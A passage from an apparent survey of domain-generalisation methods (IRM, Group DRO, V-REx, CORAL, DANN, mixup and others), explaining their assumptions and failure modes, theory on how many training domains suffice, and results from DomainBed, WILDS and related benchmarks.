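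Solving the two-level problem is impractical for a neural network, so *Invariant Risk Minimization* replaces it with a penalty. In this version, IRMv1, $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself and $w$ shrinks to a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e=1}^{d}\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The derivative measures how quickly the risk on domain $e$ would change if one scaled all the predictions slightly up or down. It is zero when no such rescaling would lower the risk. The constant $\lambda\ge 0$ sets the weight of the penalty. For squared error, a zero penalty means that $\mathbb E[(\Phi(X)-Y)\,\Phi(X)]=0$ in every training domain. In the example, $X_1$ and the constant zero are the only linear predictors that satisfy this. $X_1$ has the lower risk, so IRMv1 with a large $\lambda$ finds the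 safe predictor from two domains.

IRM assumes that the expected label given some useful representation, $\mathbb E[Y\mid\Phi(X)]$, is the same in every domain. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that under pure covariate shift the whole input already meets this condition, so IRM has nothing to remove and should do no better than ERM. In the six DomainBed datasets other than Colored MNIST, the domain seems to change how the images look more than how they should be labelled. If so, IRM's constraint excludes little on those datasets.

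The penalty in IRMv1 is also weaker than the constraint it replaces. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows this on the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, with the noise levels changed so that shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 75% in the other and 10% in the test domain. The table gives the loss of each solution, which is half the squared error for labels of $-1$ and $1$. "Scalar IRM" is the limit of IRMv1 as $\lambda$ grows.

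| Predictor | Training domain, colour 80% | Training domain, colour 75% | Test domain, colour 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, two-level problem | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Scalar IRM does worse than ERM on the test domain because two predictors that use colour also pass the rescaling test in every domain, and one of them has a lower training loss than the shape rule. Raising $\lambda$ from zero makes the solution rely more on colour. Adding domains does not help if colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each of them.

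Accuracy would not reveal this failure. All three trained predictors in the table go by shape whenever shape and colour conflict, so they are all right 90% of the time in every domain and differ only in confidence. The harm was also smaller in practice. When the researchers trained a standard small network on images with these noise levels, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM.

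Limited data also cause a problem. Scalar IRM finds the shape rule when shape agrees with the label exactly 75% of the time in each of three domains. But when the same paper shifts these rates by half a percentage point or less, as random sampling would, the only solution left is to predict zero for everything. A moderate $\lambda$ makes the method tolerate such noise, but nobody has a principled way to choose it.

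### Using the risks: Group DRO and V-REx

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the risk on the worst training domain:

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{e\in\{1,\dots,d\}}R^e(f).$$

The loss on a mixture of domains is never higher than the loss on the worst single domain, so this objective also protects against every mixture of the training domains. It assumes that the test domain is such a mixture. In the numerical example, fitting the harder domain, with $\sigma^2=20$, gives $0.05X_1+0.95X_2$, which relies on $X_2$ slightly more than ERM does. Colored MNIST shows the same weakness when the 10% domain is held out. The colour rule is right 80% of the time in its worst training domain and the shape rule only 75%, so the Group DRO objective still favours the colour rule.

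DomainBed's implementation of Group DRO gives each domain $e$ a weight $q_e$. After each batch it multiplies $q_e$ by $\exp(\eta\,\ell_e)$, where $\ell_e$ is the current loss on domain $e$ and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Training then minimises the weighted loss, so domains with high losses count for more.

DomainBed puts the method to a harder use than the one that made it well known. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, defined each group by a combination of label and spurious attribute. In their Waterbirds dataset, for example, waterbirds photographed against land form one group, with 56 of the 4,795 training images. Minimising the worst group's loss then directly penalises reliance on the background. In DomainBed the groups are whole domains, so a camera that records coyotes mostly in front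 of scrub contributes one average loss, which the few coyotes on bare rock barely affect.

Sagawa and colleagues also found that Group DRO needs unusually strong regularisation. A large network can reach almost zero loss on every training example, and so in every group, which leaves no worst group to improve. They trained networks to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the spurious attribute. With standard settings, ERM and Group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. With the penalty on large weights raised from 0.0001 to 0.1, Group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%. Stopping training early had a similar effect. DomainBed's search covers weight penalties only up to 0.01 on its photographic datasets. The two studies used different optimisers, so their penalties are not strictly comparable, but DomainBed may never have tested Group DRO in the conditions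 that suit it.

Krueger and colleagues extend Group DRO beyond mixtures by allowing negative weights on the domains:

$$\min_f\ \max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\ \sum_{e=1}^{d}\lambda_e R^e(f).$$

With $\lambda_{\min}=0$ this is Group DRO. A negative $\lambda_{\min}$ also covers domains that continue the trend between the training domains. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule has error rates of 10% and 20% in the two training domains. Weights of $-1$ and $2$ describe a domain where colour agrees with the label 70% of the time, so the colour rule's error is $2\times 20\%-10\%=30\%$. The shape rule's error stays at 25%, so the shape rule is better there. Weights of $-7$ and $8$ describe exactly the test domain, where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time.

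In practice, Krueger and colleagues preferred a simpler version that penalises differences between the risks. DomainBed includes this one, called V-REx:

$$\min_f\ \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^d(f)\big)+\sum_{e=1}^{d}R^e(f).$$

$\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the $d$ risks and $\beta\ge0$ sets the weight of the penalty. A large $\beta$ can raise the risk on the easiest domain just to bring it closer to the others. V-REx therefore relies on the assumption that the best invariant predictor does equally well everywhere, which fails when some domains are harder than others. In the numerical example, the safe predictor $X_1$ has a risk of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. The only linear predictor with equal risks is $X_2$ alone, with a risk of 1 in both, so a strong penalty removes the safe input. A camera that takes blurred pictures at night could cause the same problem. Krueger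 and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx performs poorly when the noise in the label varies between domains.

V-REx can help with covariate shift, where IRM cannot. Krueger and colleagues made three variants of Colored MNIST in which the mix of digits or shades also differed between the training domains, and tried 340 random settings of each method. At the imbalances they report, IRM never did better than chance on the test domain. V-REx did so in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials on the three variants, so most of its settings also failed.

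### Matching features across domains

Another family of methods tries to make the features look alike in every domain, so that the classifier cannot tell where an image came from. One can write its penalty in a general form:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e=1}^{d}R^e(w\circ\Phi)+\gamma\sum_{e<e'}\Delta_{e,e'}(\Phi).$$

$\Delta_{e,e'}(\Phi)$ measures the distance between the feature distributions of domains $e$ and $e'$, and $\gamma\ge0$ is the weight of the penalty. CORAL (correlation alignment) compares means and covariances:

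$$\Delta_{e,e'}=\|\mu_e-\mu_{e'}\|^2+\|C_e-C_{e'}\|_F^2,$$

where $\mu_e$ is the mean feature vector in domain $e$, $C_e$ is the covariance matrix and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) compares whole distributions using a kernel $k$, a function that scores the similarity of two feature vectors:

$$\Delta_{e,e'}=\mathbb E\,k(u,u')+\mathbb E\,k(v,v')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(u,v).$$

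Here $u$ and $u'$ are the features of two random images from domain $e$, and $v$ and $v'$ are the features of two random images from domain $e'$. The value is large when images resemble others from their own domain more than they resemble images from the other domain.

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) replace the formula with a second network, the discriminator $g$, which learns to guess an image's domain from its features:

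$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \max_{g}\ \sum_{e=1}^{d}R^e(w\circ\Phi)-\lambda\,L(g\circ\Phi).$$

Here $L$ is the discriminator's loss and $\lambda\ge0$ is again a weight. Training adjusts $g$ to lower $L$ and $\Phi$ to raise it, until the features carry little information about the domain.

All three methods assume that useful features have the same distribution in every domain. This assumption fails whenever the class proportions differ. Suppose coyotes make up 80% of the images at one camera and 40% at another. If the features have the same distribution at both cameras, any classifier that uses them must predict "coyote" equally often at each. Its two error rates must then add up to at least 40%, however clear the pictures are. Terra Incognita has this problem because the mix of species differs between its locations. In the numerical example, no linear feature can be matched exactly, because the variance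 of every linear combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$ differs between the two domains.

Class-conditional DANN (C-DANN) avoids the problem of differing class proportions by matching features separately within each class, so that $P(\Phi(X)\mid Y=y)$ is the same in every domain for each label $y$. It fails when the make-up of a class differs between domains. If one camera overlooks a den and photographs mostly coyote pups, while another photographs adults, matching the coyote features means discarding the body size and proportions that distinguish pups from adults. Those features may also help to tell coyotes from bobcats.

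### Mixing, rehearsing and other strategies

Inter-domain mixup trains on blends of images. It takes two examples from different domains, $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$, and creates a new one:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x',\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y+(1-\lambda)y',$$

with $\lambda$ drawn at random between 0 and 1 from a $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. The method assumes that labels should change in proportion as one image fades into another. It cannot remove a spurious feature that points the same way in all the training domains. Blending two red digits labelled 1 gives another red image labelled 1.

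Meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG) rehearses the test during training. At each step it divides the training domains into two sets, with average losses $F(\theta)$ and $G(\theta)$ for network weights $\theta$, and minimises

$$F(\theta)+\beta\,G\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)\big).$$

The second term is the loss on one set after a trial update on the other, with step size $\alpha$. Updates that help across domains therefore count for more, in proportion to $\beta$. This assumes that the shift to the test domain resembles the shifts among the training domains. Training on daytime cameras, for example, prepares a network poorly for a camera that works at night.

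Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include four more methods. Marginal transfer learning gives the classifier a summary of the domain as an additional input, and ARM computes that summary with a separate network; both need the summary to be informative about an unseen domain. Style-agnostic networks randomise the style of images while keeping their content, which is harmful if style helps identify the class, as coat texture may for animal species. Representation self-challenging repeatedly switches off the most active features so that the network learns to use others, which is counterproductive when the most active feature is the reliable one.

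Later methods compare gradients, the directions in which each domain would change the network's weights. *SAND-mask* (Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2021) builds on a rule that updates a weight only if its gradient has the same sign in enough domains. The rule assumes that spurious features produce gradients whose signs differ between domains. With few domains, matching signs are weak evidence, because three random signs would all match a quarter of the time.

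### What a tie with ERM leaves open

Most of these methods contain ERM as a special case. Setting $\lambda$ to zero in IRMv1 or DANN, $\beta$ to zero in V-REx or MLDG, or $\gamma$ to zero in CORAL or MMD reduces the method to ERM. Group DRO with $\eta=0$ weights the domains equally. In DomainBed this is equivalent to ERM, because the benchmark draws a batch of the same size from each domain. Mixup approaches ERM as $\alpha$ goes to zero, because each blend becomes nearly identical to one of its two images.

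DomainBed's random search can nearly turn off the IRM and V-REx penalties, though it never sets their weights to exactly zero. It draws the weights from between 0.1 and 100,000. It also varies how long training warms up before the full penalty applies, from 1 to 10,000 steps, and a long warm-up leaves the full penalty little time to act. Shahtalebi and colleagues note that nobody has a sound way to choose when to end the warm-up without data resembling the test domain.

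Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say this overlap is why most methods in DomainBed can match ERM. A tie may therefore mean that the search selected settings under which the method barely differs from ERM. It is good evidence that tuning the method in the same way will gain little, but poor evidence about how the method performs with settings that make it differ more from ERM.

Two methods may also tie because both rely on the same spurious features. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, show that ERM can use a spurious feature even when an invariant one predicts the label perfectly and is easy to learn. They conclude that ERM's competitive scores do not show that it avoids such failures, and may only mean that nobody has yet found a substantial improvement.

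### How many domains a method needs

A method may also tie with ERM because the training domains do not contain enough information to identify the invariant predictor. The guarantee for linear models in *Invariant Risk Minimization* requires more than $p-r+p/r$ sufficiently different training domains, where $p$ is the number of input dimensions and $r$ is the rank of the representation, roughly the number of independent features it keeps. With 20 inputs and 10 features, that means more than 12 domains. This condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In the paper's simulations with 20 inputs, IRM recovered the causal coefficients more accurately than ERM from only three domains. *Invariant Risk Minimization* also notes that two domains are often enough.

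Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found an exact threshold for a particular model. Each label $y$ is $-1$ or $1$. The invariant features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c$ and the same variance in every domain. The $m$ spurious features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, both of which depend on the domain $e$. The input is a linear mixture of all these features, and the learner has unlimited data from each of $d$ domains. Apart from degenerate cases, the solution to the IRM problem is the best invariant predictor if and only if

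$$d>m.$$

With fewer domains, some combination of spurious features looks invariant. Take two spurious features of a camera-trap image, greenness and brightness, with equal noise. Suppose the average coyote image at one camera lies 2 units above the midpoint in greenness and 1 in brightness, with bobcats equally far below. At another camera the figures are 1 and 2. The sum of the two features is 3 for the average coyote at both cameras, so the same classifier on that sum is best at both, which satisfies IRM's invariance condition. Using the sum also lowers the training risk, so IRM's solution will include it. More photographs from these two cameras would not reveal that the sum varies between cameras, but a third camera with figures of 1 and 1 would, because the sum there is 2.

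For non-linear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more negative result. They construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training data and behaves like ERM elsewhere, including on almost every input from a sufficiently different test domain. Its IRM penalty is tiny, and it matches the best invariant predictor on all but an exponentially small fraction of training examples. The proof shows that the objective allows such a predictor, but not that training would find it. The results extend to V-REx and similar objectives. Krueger and colleagues prove a positive result for risk extrapolation in a linear causal model, but it requires domains covering three distinct interventions on each input variable, so the number of domains needed again grows with the number of variables.

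These theorems are about recovering an invariant predictor. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, have the weaker goal of finding a rule whose error stays below a threshold $\tau$ on nearly all new domains. They assume that the training domains are a random sample from some distribution over domains, and that some rule in the class under consideration beats $\tau$ by a margin $\alpha$ on all of them. They assume nothing else about how the domains are related.

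The answer depends on a quantity they call the domain shattering dimension, $s$. It is the size of the largest set of domains for which, whichever subset one picks, some rule in the class has error below $\tau-\alpha$ on that subset and above $\tau$ on the rest. When $s$ is large, success on some domains says little about success on others. Choosing the rule with the lowest error on its worst training domain, which is the aim of Group DRO, guarantees with probability $1-\delta$ that the share of new domains with error above $\tau$ is at most of order

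$$\frac{s\log^2 d+\log(1/\delta)}{d}.$$

Dwork and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound for a slightly enlarged family of domains, so no algorithm could do much better in general. If $s$ is 10, three domains are too few for any guarantee, but several thousand could keep the share of failures small. If all the domains are similar enough, $s$ is 1 and far fewer are needed.

They add a toy case in which pooling the data leads to the wrong choice. One rule has an error of 30% on every domain. Another has no errors on half the domains and an error of 50% on the other half. ERM picks the uneven rule because its average error is only 25%, even though it does no better than chance on half the domains. DomainBed would also favour the uneven rule, because it averages accuracy over test domains and would score it 75% against 70% for the steady one. A method that picked the steady rule,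 as Dwork and colleagues want, would therefore appear to lose to ERM. The worst-region score that WILDS uses for satellite images would put the steady rule first.

DomainBed offers two training domains on Colored MNIST, five on Rotated MNIST and DomainNet, and three on the other four datasets. Two may be enough for Colored MNIST, which has a single spurious feature. Photographs from different cameras can differ in vegetation, light, viewpoint and much else, and with only three cameras, many combinations of these can look stable by coincidence. Nagarajan and colleagues similarly argue that the three or four domains of datasets such as PACS and VLCS hardly represent any wider distribution of domains. A method that would find the right features from fifty cameras may therefore tie with ERM on three, and so get the same score as a method that does not work at all. Such a method has a better chance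 of showing a benefit on the camera-trap dataset in WILDS, which has more than 200 training cameras.

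## Running DomainBed and reading its results

DomainBed gives every method the same amount of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that, with equal tuning, thirteen alternatives to ERM performed little or no better than ERM on average. The strength of this evidence depends on the details of the procedure and on whether other data show the same pattern.

### The procedure step by step

For one method and one dataset, DomainBed works as follows:

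1. Hold out one domain as the test domain and train on the others. Each domain takes a turn.
2. Split every domain at random into parts of 80% and 20%. Models train on the larger parts of the training domains, and the larger part of the test domain supplies the final accuracy. The smaller parts are for choosing between models.
3. Draw 20 random hyperparameter settings and train a model with each. The search covers settings that all methods share, such as the learning rate, along with those specific to the method.
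4. Choose one of the 20 models by a fixed selection rule and measure its accuracy on the test domain.
5. Do all of this three times, with new hyperparameter settings, initial weights and splits, and report the mean and its standard error.

On PACS, one method therefore requires

$$4\text{ test domains}\times 20\text{ settings}\times 3\text{ repetitions}=240\text{ models}.$$

The selection rule keeps one model from each batch of 20, so the reported average comes from 12 models. Leave-one-domain-out validation, one of DomainBed's three selection rules, requires training up to 720 further models, because it scores each setting by retraining without each of the three training domains in turn.

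The repetition in the last step is stricter than common practice. Researchers often rerun a method with several random seeds but ignore the randomness of the hyperparameter search. In their preprint, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that one method may then beat another because of a lucky search, which the error bars would not show. They also tried more than 20 settings per search and found no significant improvement.

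Every method starts from the same backbone, ResNet-50, except on the two digit datasets. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer image network already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. DomainBed fine-tunes the whole network, not just the last layer. It augments the training images by randomly cropping them, resizing them to 224 by 224 pixels, randomly flipping them horizontally, randomly changing their colours, and turning about one in ten greyscale. For the digits, DomainBed uses a small convolutional network and no augmentation.

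The study has two versions. The July 2020 preprint compares nine algorithms using 45,900 trained networks. The version published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2021 compares fourteen, using 58,000.

The conference version also makes a weaker claim about the earlier literature than the preprint. In the preprint, ERM beat the best published result on each of four datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. By the time of the conference version, representation self-challenging had a published score of 87.8% on PACS, and ERM scored 85.5%. ERM still led on average over the four datasets, by 81.9% to 81.6%, but most of that lead came from Rotated MNIST, where it had the advantage of a larger training set. On the other three datasets, ERM led by 76.5% to 76.4% on average.

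### How the fourteen algorithms scored

The next table gives the conference version's percentage accuracies on the test domains. The selection rule, training-domain validation, picks the model with the best accuracy on the 20% of the training-domain data held back from training. The last column averages all seven datasets, including the two digit datasets.

| Algorithm | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of seven |
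|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 78.8 | 86.2 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 67.5 |
| Style-agnostic networks (SagNet) | 77.8 | 86.3 | 68.1 | 48.6 | 40.3 | 67.2 |
| Inter-domain mixup | 77.4 | 84.6 | 68.1 | 47.9 | 39.2 | 66.7 |
| MLDG | 77.2 | 84.9 | 66.8 | 47.7 | 41.2 | 66.7 |
| **ERM** | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 66.6 |
| Marginal transfer learning | 77.2 | 84.6 | 66.4 | 45.6 | 40.6 | 66.2 |
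| DANN | 78.6 | 83.6 | 65.9 | 46.7 | 38.3 | 66.1 |
| ARM | 77.6 | 85.1 | 64.8 | 45.5 | 35.5 | 66.1 |
| Representation self-challenging | 77.1 | 85.2 | 65.5 | 46.6 | 38.9 | 66.1 |
| C-DANN | 77.5 | 82.6 | 65.8 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 65.6 |
| V-REx | 78.3 | 84.9 | 66.4 | 46.4 | 33.6 | 65.6 |
| IRM | 78.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 65.4 |
| Group DRO | 76.7 | 84.4 | 66.0 | 43.2 | 33.3 | 64.8 |
| MMD | 77.5 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 42.2 | 23.4 | 63.3 |

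CORAL has the highest average, 0.9 points above ERM. On the five datasets shown separately, its lead is 1.3 points. The overall lead is smaller because the average also includes the digit datasets, and nearly every method scores about 52% on Colored MNIST and 98% on Rotated MNIST.

The differences in average score at the bottom of the table come mostly from DomainNet. IRM is 1.2 points behind ERM averaged over all seven datasets, but only about a quarter of a point behind without DomainNet. MMD's score of 23.4% on DomainNet has a standard error of 9.5 over three repetitions, so its best and worst repetitions must be more than 25 points apart. Training probably failed in some of them. Someone choosing a method for camera traps would learn more from the Terra Incognita column than from the average. IRM is 1.5 points ahead of ERM there, though ERM's standard error is 1.8.

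Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no method beats ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three selection rules. Their results contradict this for leave-one-domain-out validation, where CORAL averages 65.0% and ERM 63.2%, a lead of 1.8 points. Most of that lead comes from Terra Incognita (4.9 points) and Colored MNIST (3.0 points), where CORAL's standard errors are 1.7 and 2.8. The claim holds for training-domain validation and for oracle selection, which uses labelled data from the test domain. Under oracle selection, CORAL leads by 0.5 points.

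The exception has little practical use, because a researcher who chose CORAL models by leave-one-domain-out validation would get 65.0%, less than the 66.6% from ERM with training-domain validation.

Running a method under DomainBed's conditions could also change its score considerably. Representation self-challenging had a published score of 87.8% on PACS but scored 85.2% in DomainBed, slightly below ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not think such results refute earlier work, because a stronger implementation of a competing method might still beat ERM. They advise practitioners to use ERM or CORAL.

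### Why ERM did so well

DomainBed's ERM was stronger than the ERM baselines in many earlier papers, partly because some of those papers used ResNet-18, a smaller network than DomainBed's ResNet-50. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz looked for the causes of the difference by training ERM with each network, with and without data augmentation.

| ERM variant | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of these five |
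|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no augmentation | 75.8 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 35.0 | 35.8 | 57.4 |
| ResNet-18, augmentation | 75.8 | 79.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 | 58.0 |
| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 78.6 | 83.2 | 67.7 | 41.5 | 41.4 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-50, augmentation | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |

They report a gain of 3.7 points from the larger network and 0.5 from augmentation. Both figures are averages over seven datasets, including the digit datasets, which use neither ResNet nor augmentation. On the five datasets in the table, ResNet-50 adds 5.0 points without augmentation and 5.3 with it. Either gain is about four times CORAL's lead over ERM.

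Augmentation adds less than a point on average but almost five points on Terra Incognita, perhaps because random crops and colour changes imitate some of the differences between cameras. On the other datasets, augmentation mostly makes no difference or lowers accuracy by about a point; the one clear exception is PACS with ResNet-50. The effect might be larger for a network trained from scratch, because both ResNets were pretrained on augmented images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a pretrained model's DomainBed score depends mainly on its ImageNet accuracy.

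They also warn against reading too much into their negative result. Nobody can prove a general statement such as "this method does not outperform ERM", because it doesn't specify the datasets, networks or search ranges. Experiments can only test it for particular choices of these, and readers have to judge whether those choices resemble their own. Four later sets of experiments used quite different settings.

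### Ten realistic datasets

If the methods in DomainBed fail because its datasets have too few domains, they should do better on WILDS, where several datasets have hundreds or thousands. Koh and colleagues trained ERM, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO on the ten WILDS datasets. They tuned each method on a validation set from separate domains, such as cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test set. Each dataset has its own metric, and higher is always better.

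| Dataset | Domains | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps (iWildCam2020) | 323 cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumour tissue (Camelyon17) | 5 hospitals | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Cell images (RxRx1) | 51 experimental batches | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Molecules (OGB-MolPCBA) | 120,084 molecular scaffolds | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Wheat heads (GlobalWheat) | 47 places and times | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
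| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 16 demographic groups | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Land use from satellites (FMoW) | 16 years × 5 regions | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Wealth from satellites (PovertyMap) | 23 countries × urban or rural | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 2,586 users | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Code completion (Py150) | 8,421 repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

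ERM has the highest score on eight of the ten datasets. On the camera traps, CORAL scored 1.8 points higher than ERM, and having many cameras may have helped. But IRM's score there was less than half of ERM's. IRM also did badly on the molecules, despite their huge number of domains. That dataset averages fewer than four molecules per scaffold, so IRM has very little data to judge whether a classifier is the best one for a given scaffold. The order of the methods on tumour tissue means little, because the scores there had standard deviations of six to eight points across runs.

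The clear exception is CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments and the score is accuracy on the demographic group where the model does worst. Group DRO beat ERM by 14 points. But all of the groups appear in training, so this is a subpopulation shift, the problem Group DRO was designed for. CORAL and IRM also gained about ten points, which Koh and colleagues attribute to their implementation, because it samples the rare groups more often. Even Group DRO's 70.0% is far below ERM's average accuracy over all comments, 92.2%.

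Koh and colleagues also measured how much of ERM's error the shift itself causes. For the camera traps, they compared ERM's score on new photographs from the training cameras, 47.0, with its score on photographs from new cameras, 31.0. CORAL's improvement therefore recovers about a ninth of the 16-point loss. This comparison is reasonable when there are many cameras and the held-out ones are chosen at random, since the two groups should be about equally difficult. It would mislead for wheat, because wheat grows more densely in some regions and is harder to count there. For wheat, they trained a second model on a mixture that included the test regions and evaluated both models on test-region images. The second model scored 63.3 and the original model 49.6, so the difficulty of the images alone does not explain the original model's low score.

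Changing the hyperparameters or the network moved WILDS scores more than changing the method usually did. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found that minor changes to hyperparameters improved the baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on the satellite images of land use. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a third-party list of published camera-trap scores from 2022 and 2023, gives 41.4 for ERM with a large vision transformer and 34.6 for the best CORAL variant. These scores are comparable with the original ones because, according to the WILDS website, the 2.0 update did not change the labelled data or the metrics. But the entries come from different papers without a shared tuning budget, and the larger networks also had different pretraining.

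Results on graph data are less uniform. GOOD's *Leaderboard* includes GOOD-HIV, a dataset of molecules with test sets that differ from the training data in scaffold or size. On new scaffolds, ERM scored 69.6 and CORAL 70.7, with standard deviations above two points. When size varied, DANN outscored ERM by 62.4 to 59.2 on one split and 65.2 to 61.9 on another.

### Training on wrong labels

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, looked for conditions in which the alternatives do beat ERM and found one in mislabelled training data. A large network can reach zero training error in two ways. It can rely on a spurious feature and memorise the examples where that feature misleads, or it can rely on invariant features and memorise only the examples with wrong labels. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the true label with probability $\gamma$, and errors flip each label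 with probability $\eta$. Out of $n$ training examples, the numbers left to memorise are about

$$n\big[(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)+\gamma\eta\big]\quad\text{and}\quad n\eta,$$

and the difference between them is $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$. With 1,000 examples and $\gamma=0.9$, a network that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise 100 examples when all labels are correct, and one that relies on invariant features has to memorise none. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, the numbers are 300 and 250. Label noise has halved the advantage of the invariant features.

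For linear classifiers with more parameters than examples, Qiao and Low prove that this difference helps determine which solution training finds. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. Memorising an example adds $C$ on average to the squared size of the weights, but invariant features may need larger weights than spurious ones because they are harder to learn. If the squared size of the weights on the invariant features exceeds that of the weights on the spurious features by at least $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)C$, the spurious solution has smaller weights overall with high probability. This threshold falls as label noise increases and rises with more data.

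IRM makes memorising harder. In IRMv1, each example's gradient is the ERM gradient multiplied by a factor that turns negative once the prediction becomes too confident, which pushes the model away from a perfect fit. V-REx behaves similarly. Mixup has no such mechanism, and Group DRO only delays memorisation.

Experiments on Colored MNIST agreed with the analysis. Qiao and Low used the 10% domain as the test domain, as in the original experiment. ERM was competitive when there was almost no label noise, but IRM and V-REx clearly outperformed it as noise increased. Standard Colored MNIST flips a quarter of the labels, so the dataset may favour these two methods partly because of its noise.

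The advantage largely disappeared on collected images. *Understanding Domain Generalization* used four DomainBed datasets with 10% or 25% of the training labels flipped, and selected models using labelled data from the test domain. On PACS with 25% noise, ERM scored 74.5%, V-REx 73.5% and IRM 71.0%. Across the four datasets, mixup was consistently best and ERM followed closely.

Results were more mixed on Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs, two datasets with known spurious features. In the photographs, gender is spuriously correlated with hair colour. V-REx beat ERM when two training domains contained the same groups in different proportions, as in Colored MNIST, though its lead varied. With 10% noise, its worst-group accuracy was 66.6% on Waterbirds, against 64.6% for ERM, and 69.9% on hair colour, against 65.4%. When each group was its own domain, ERM was two to three points ahead.

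Qiao and Low suggest two reasons why noise did so little relative harm to ERM on real images. A pretrained network needs fewer training steps, which leaves less time to memorise. The spurious feature may also be no easier to learn than the invariant one. For instance, hair colour could be easier to recognise in a photograph than gender.

### Combining video, sound and other inputs

ERM looks weaker in MMDG-Bench, a benchmark of models that combine several kinds of input. It covers action recognition, motor fault diagnosis and sentiment analysis. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods. For each method, they tried the default hyperparameters and ten random settings, and used training-domain validation to choose between them. They then retrained the chosen setting with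 two more seeds, but did not repeat the search as DomainBed does.

They conclude that specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM. Their results on sentiment fit this conclusion, but those on kitchen actions and motors do not. The table gives accuracy for ERM, three of the specialised methods and a reference model trained on labelled data from the test domain.

| Task | ERM | MOOSA | MBCD | JAT | Trained on test domain |
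|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in three kitchens (EPIC-Kitchens), video and audio | 59.8 | 63.8 | 64.9 | 63.0 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (HAC), video and audio | 68.9 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 69.8 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults under four operating conditions (HUST Motor) | 69.9 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 70.9 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment across datasets | 65.6 | 66.6 | 62.3 | 66.1 | 75.2 |

The best method beats ERM by 5.1 points on the kitchens and 8.3 on the motors. Dong and colleagues are right that no method wins everywhere, since MBCD is the best on the kitchens and the worst on the motors. But MOOSA beats ERM in all four rows, and also with every other combination of video, audio and optical flow that Dong and colleagues tried on the two action datasets. That gives practitioners with this kind of data a reason to try MOOSA, which DomainBed's results don't give them for most of its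 methods.

The gains may have little to do with learning what stays the same across domains. MOOSA adds training tasks such as predicting one kind of input from another, and MBCD sometimes drops one input during training to keep the network from relying on it too heavily. Both could help even with a single training domain. Dong and colleagues also trained on one kitchen at a time, so there was no second domain to compare. MBCD still beat ERM by 57.0% to 51.3%, a slightly larger gain than with two training kitchens. JAT, which uses an adversary to make features similar across domains much as DANN does, gained three points on the kitchens but only about one on the motors.

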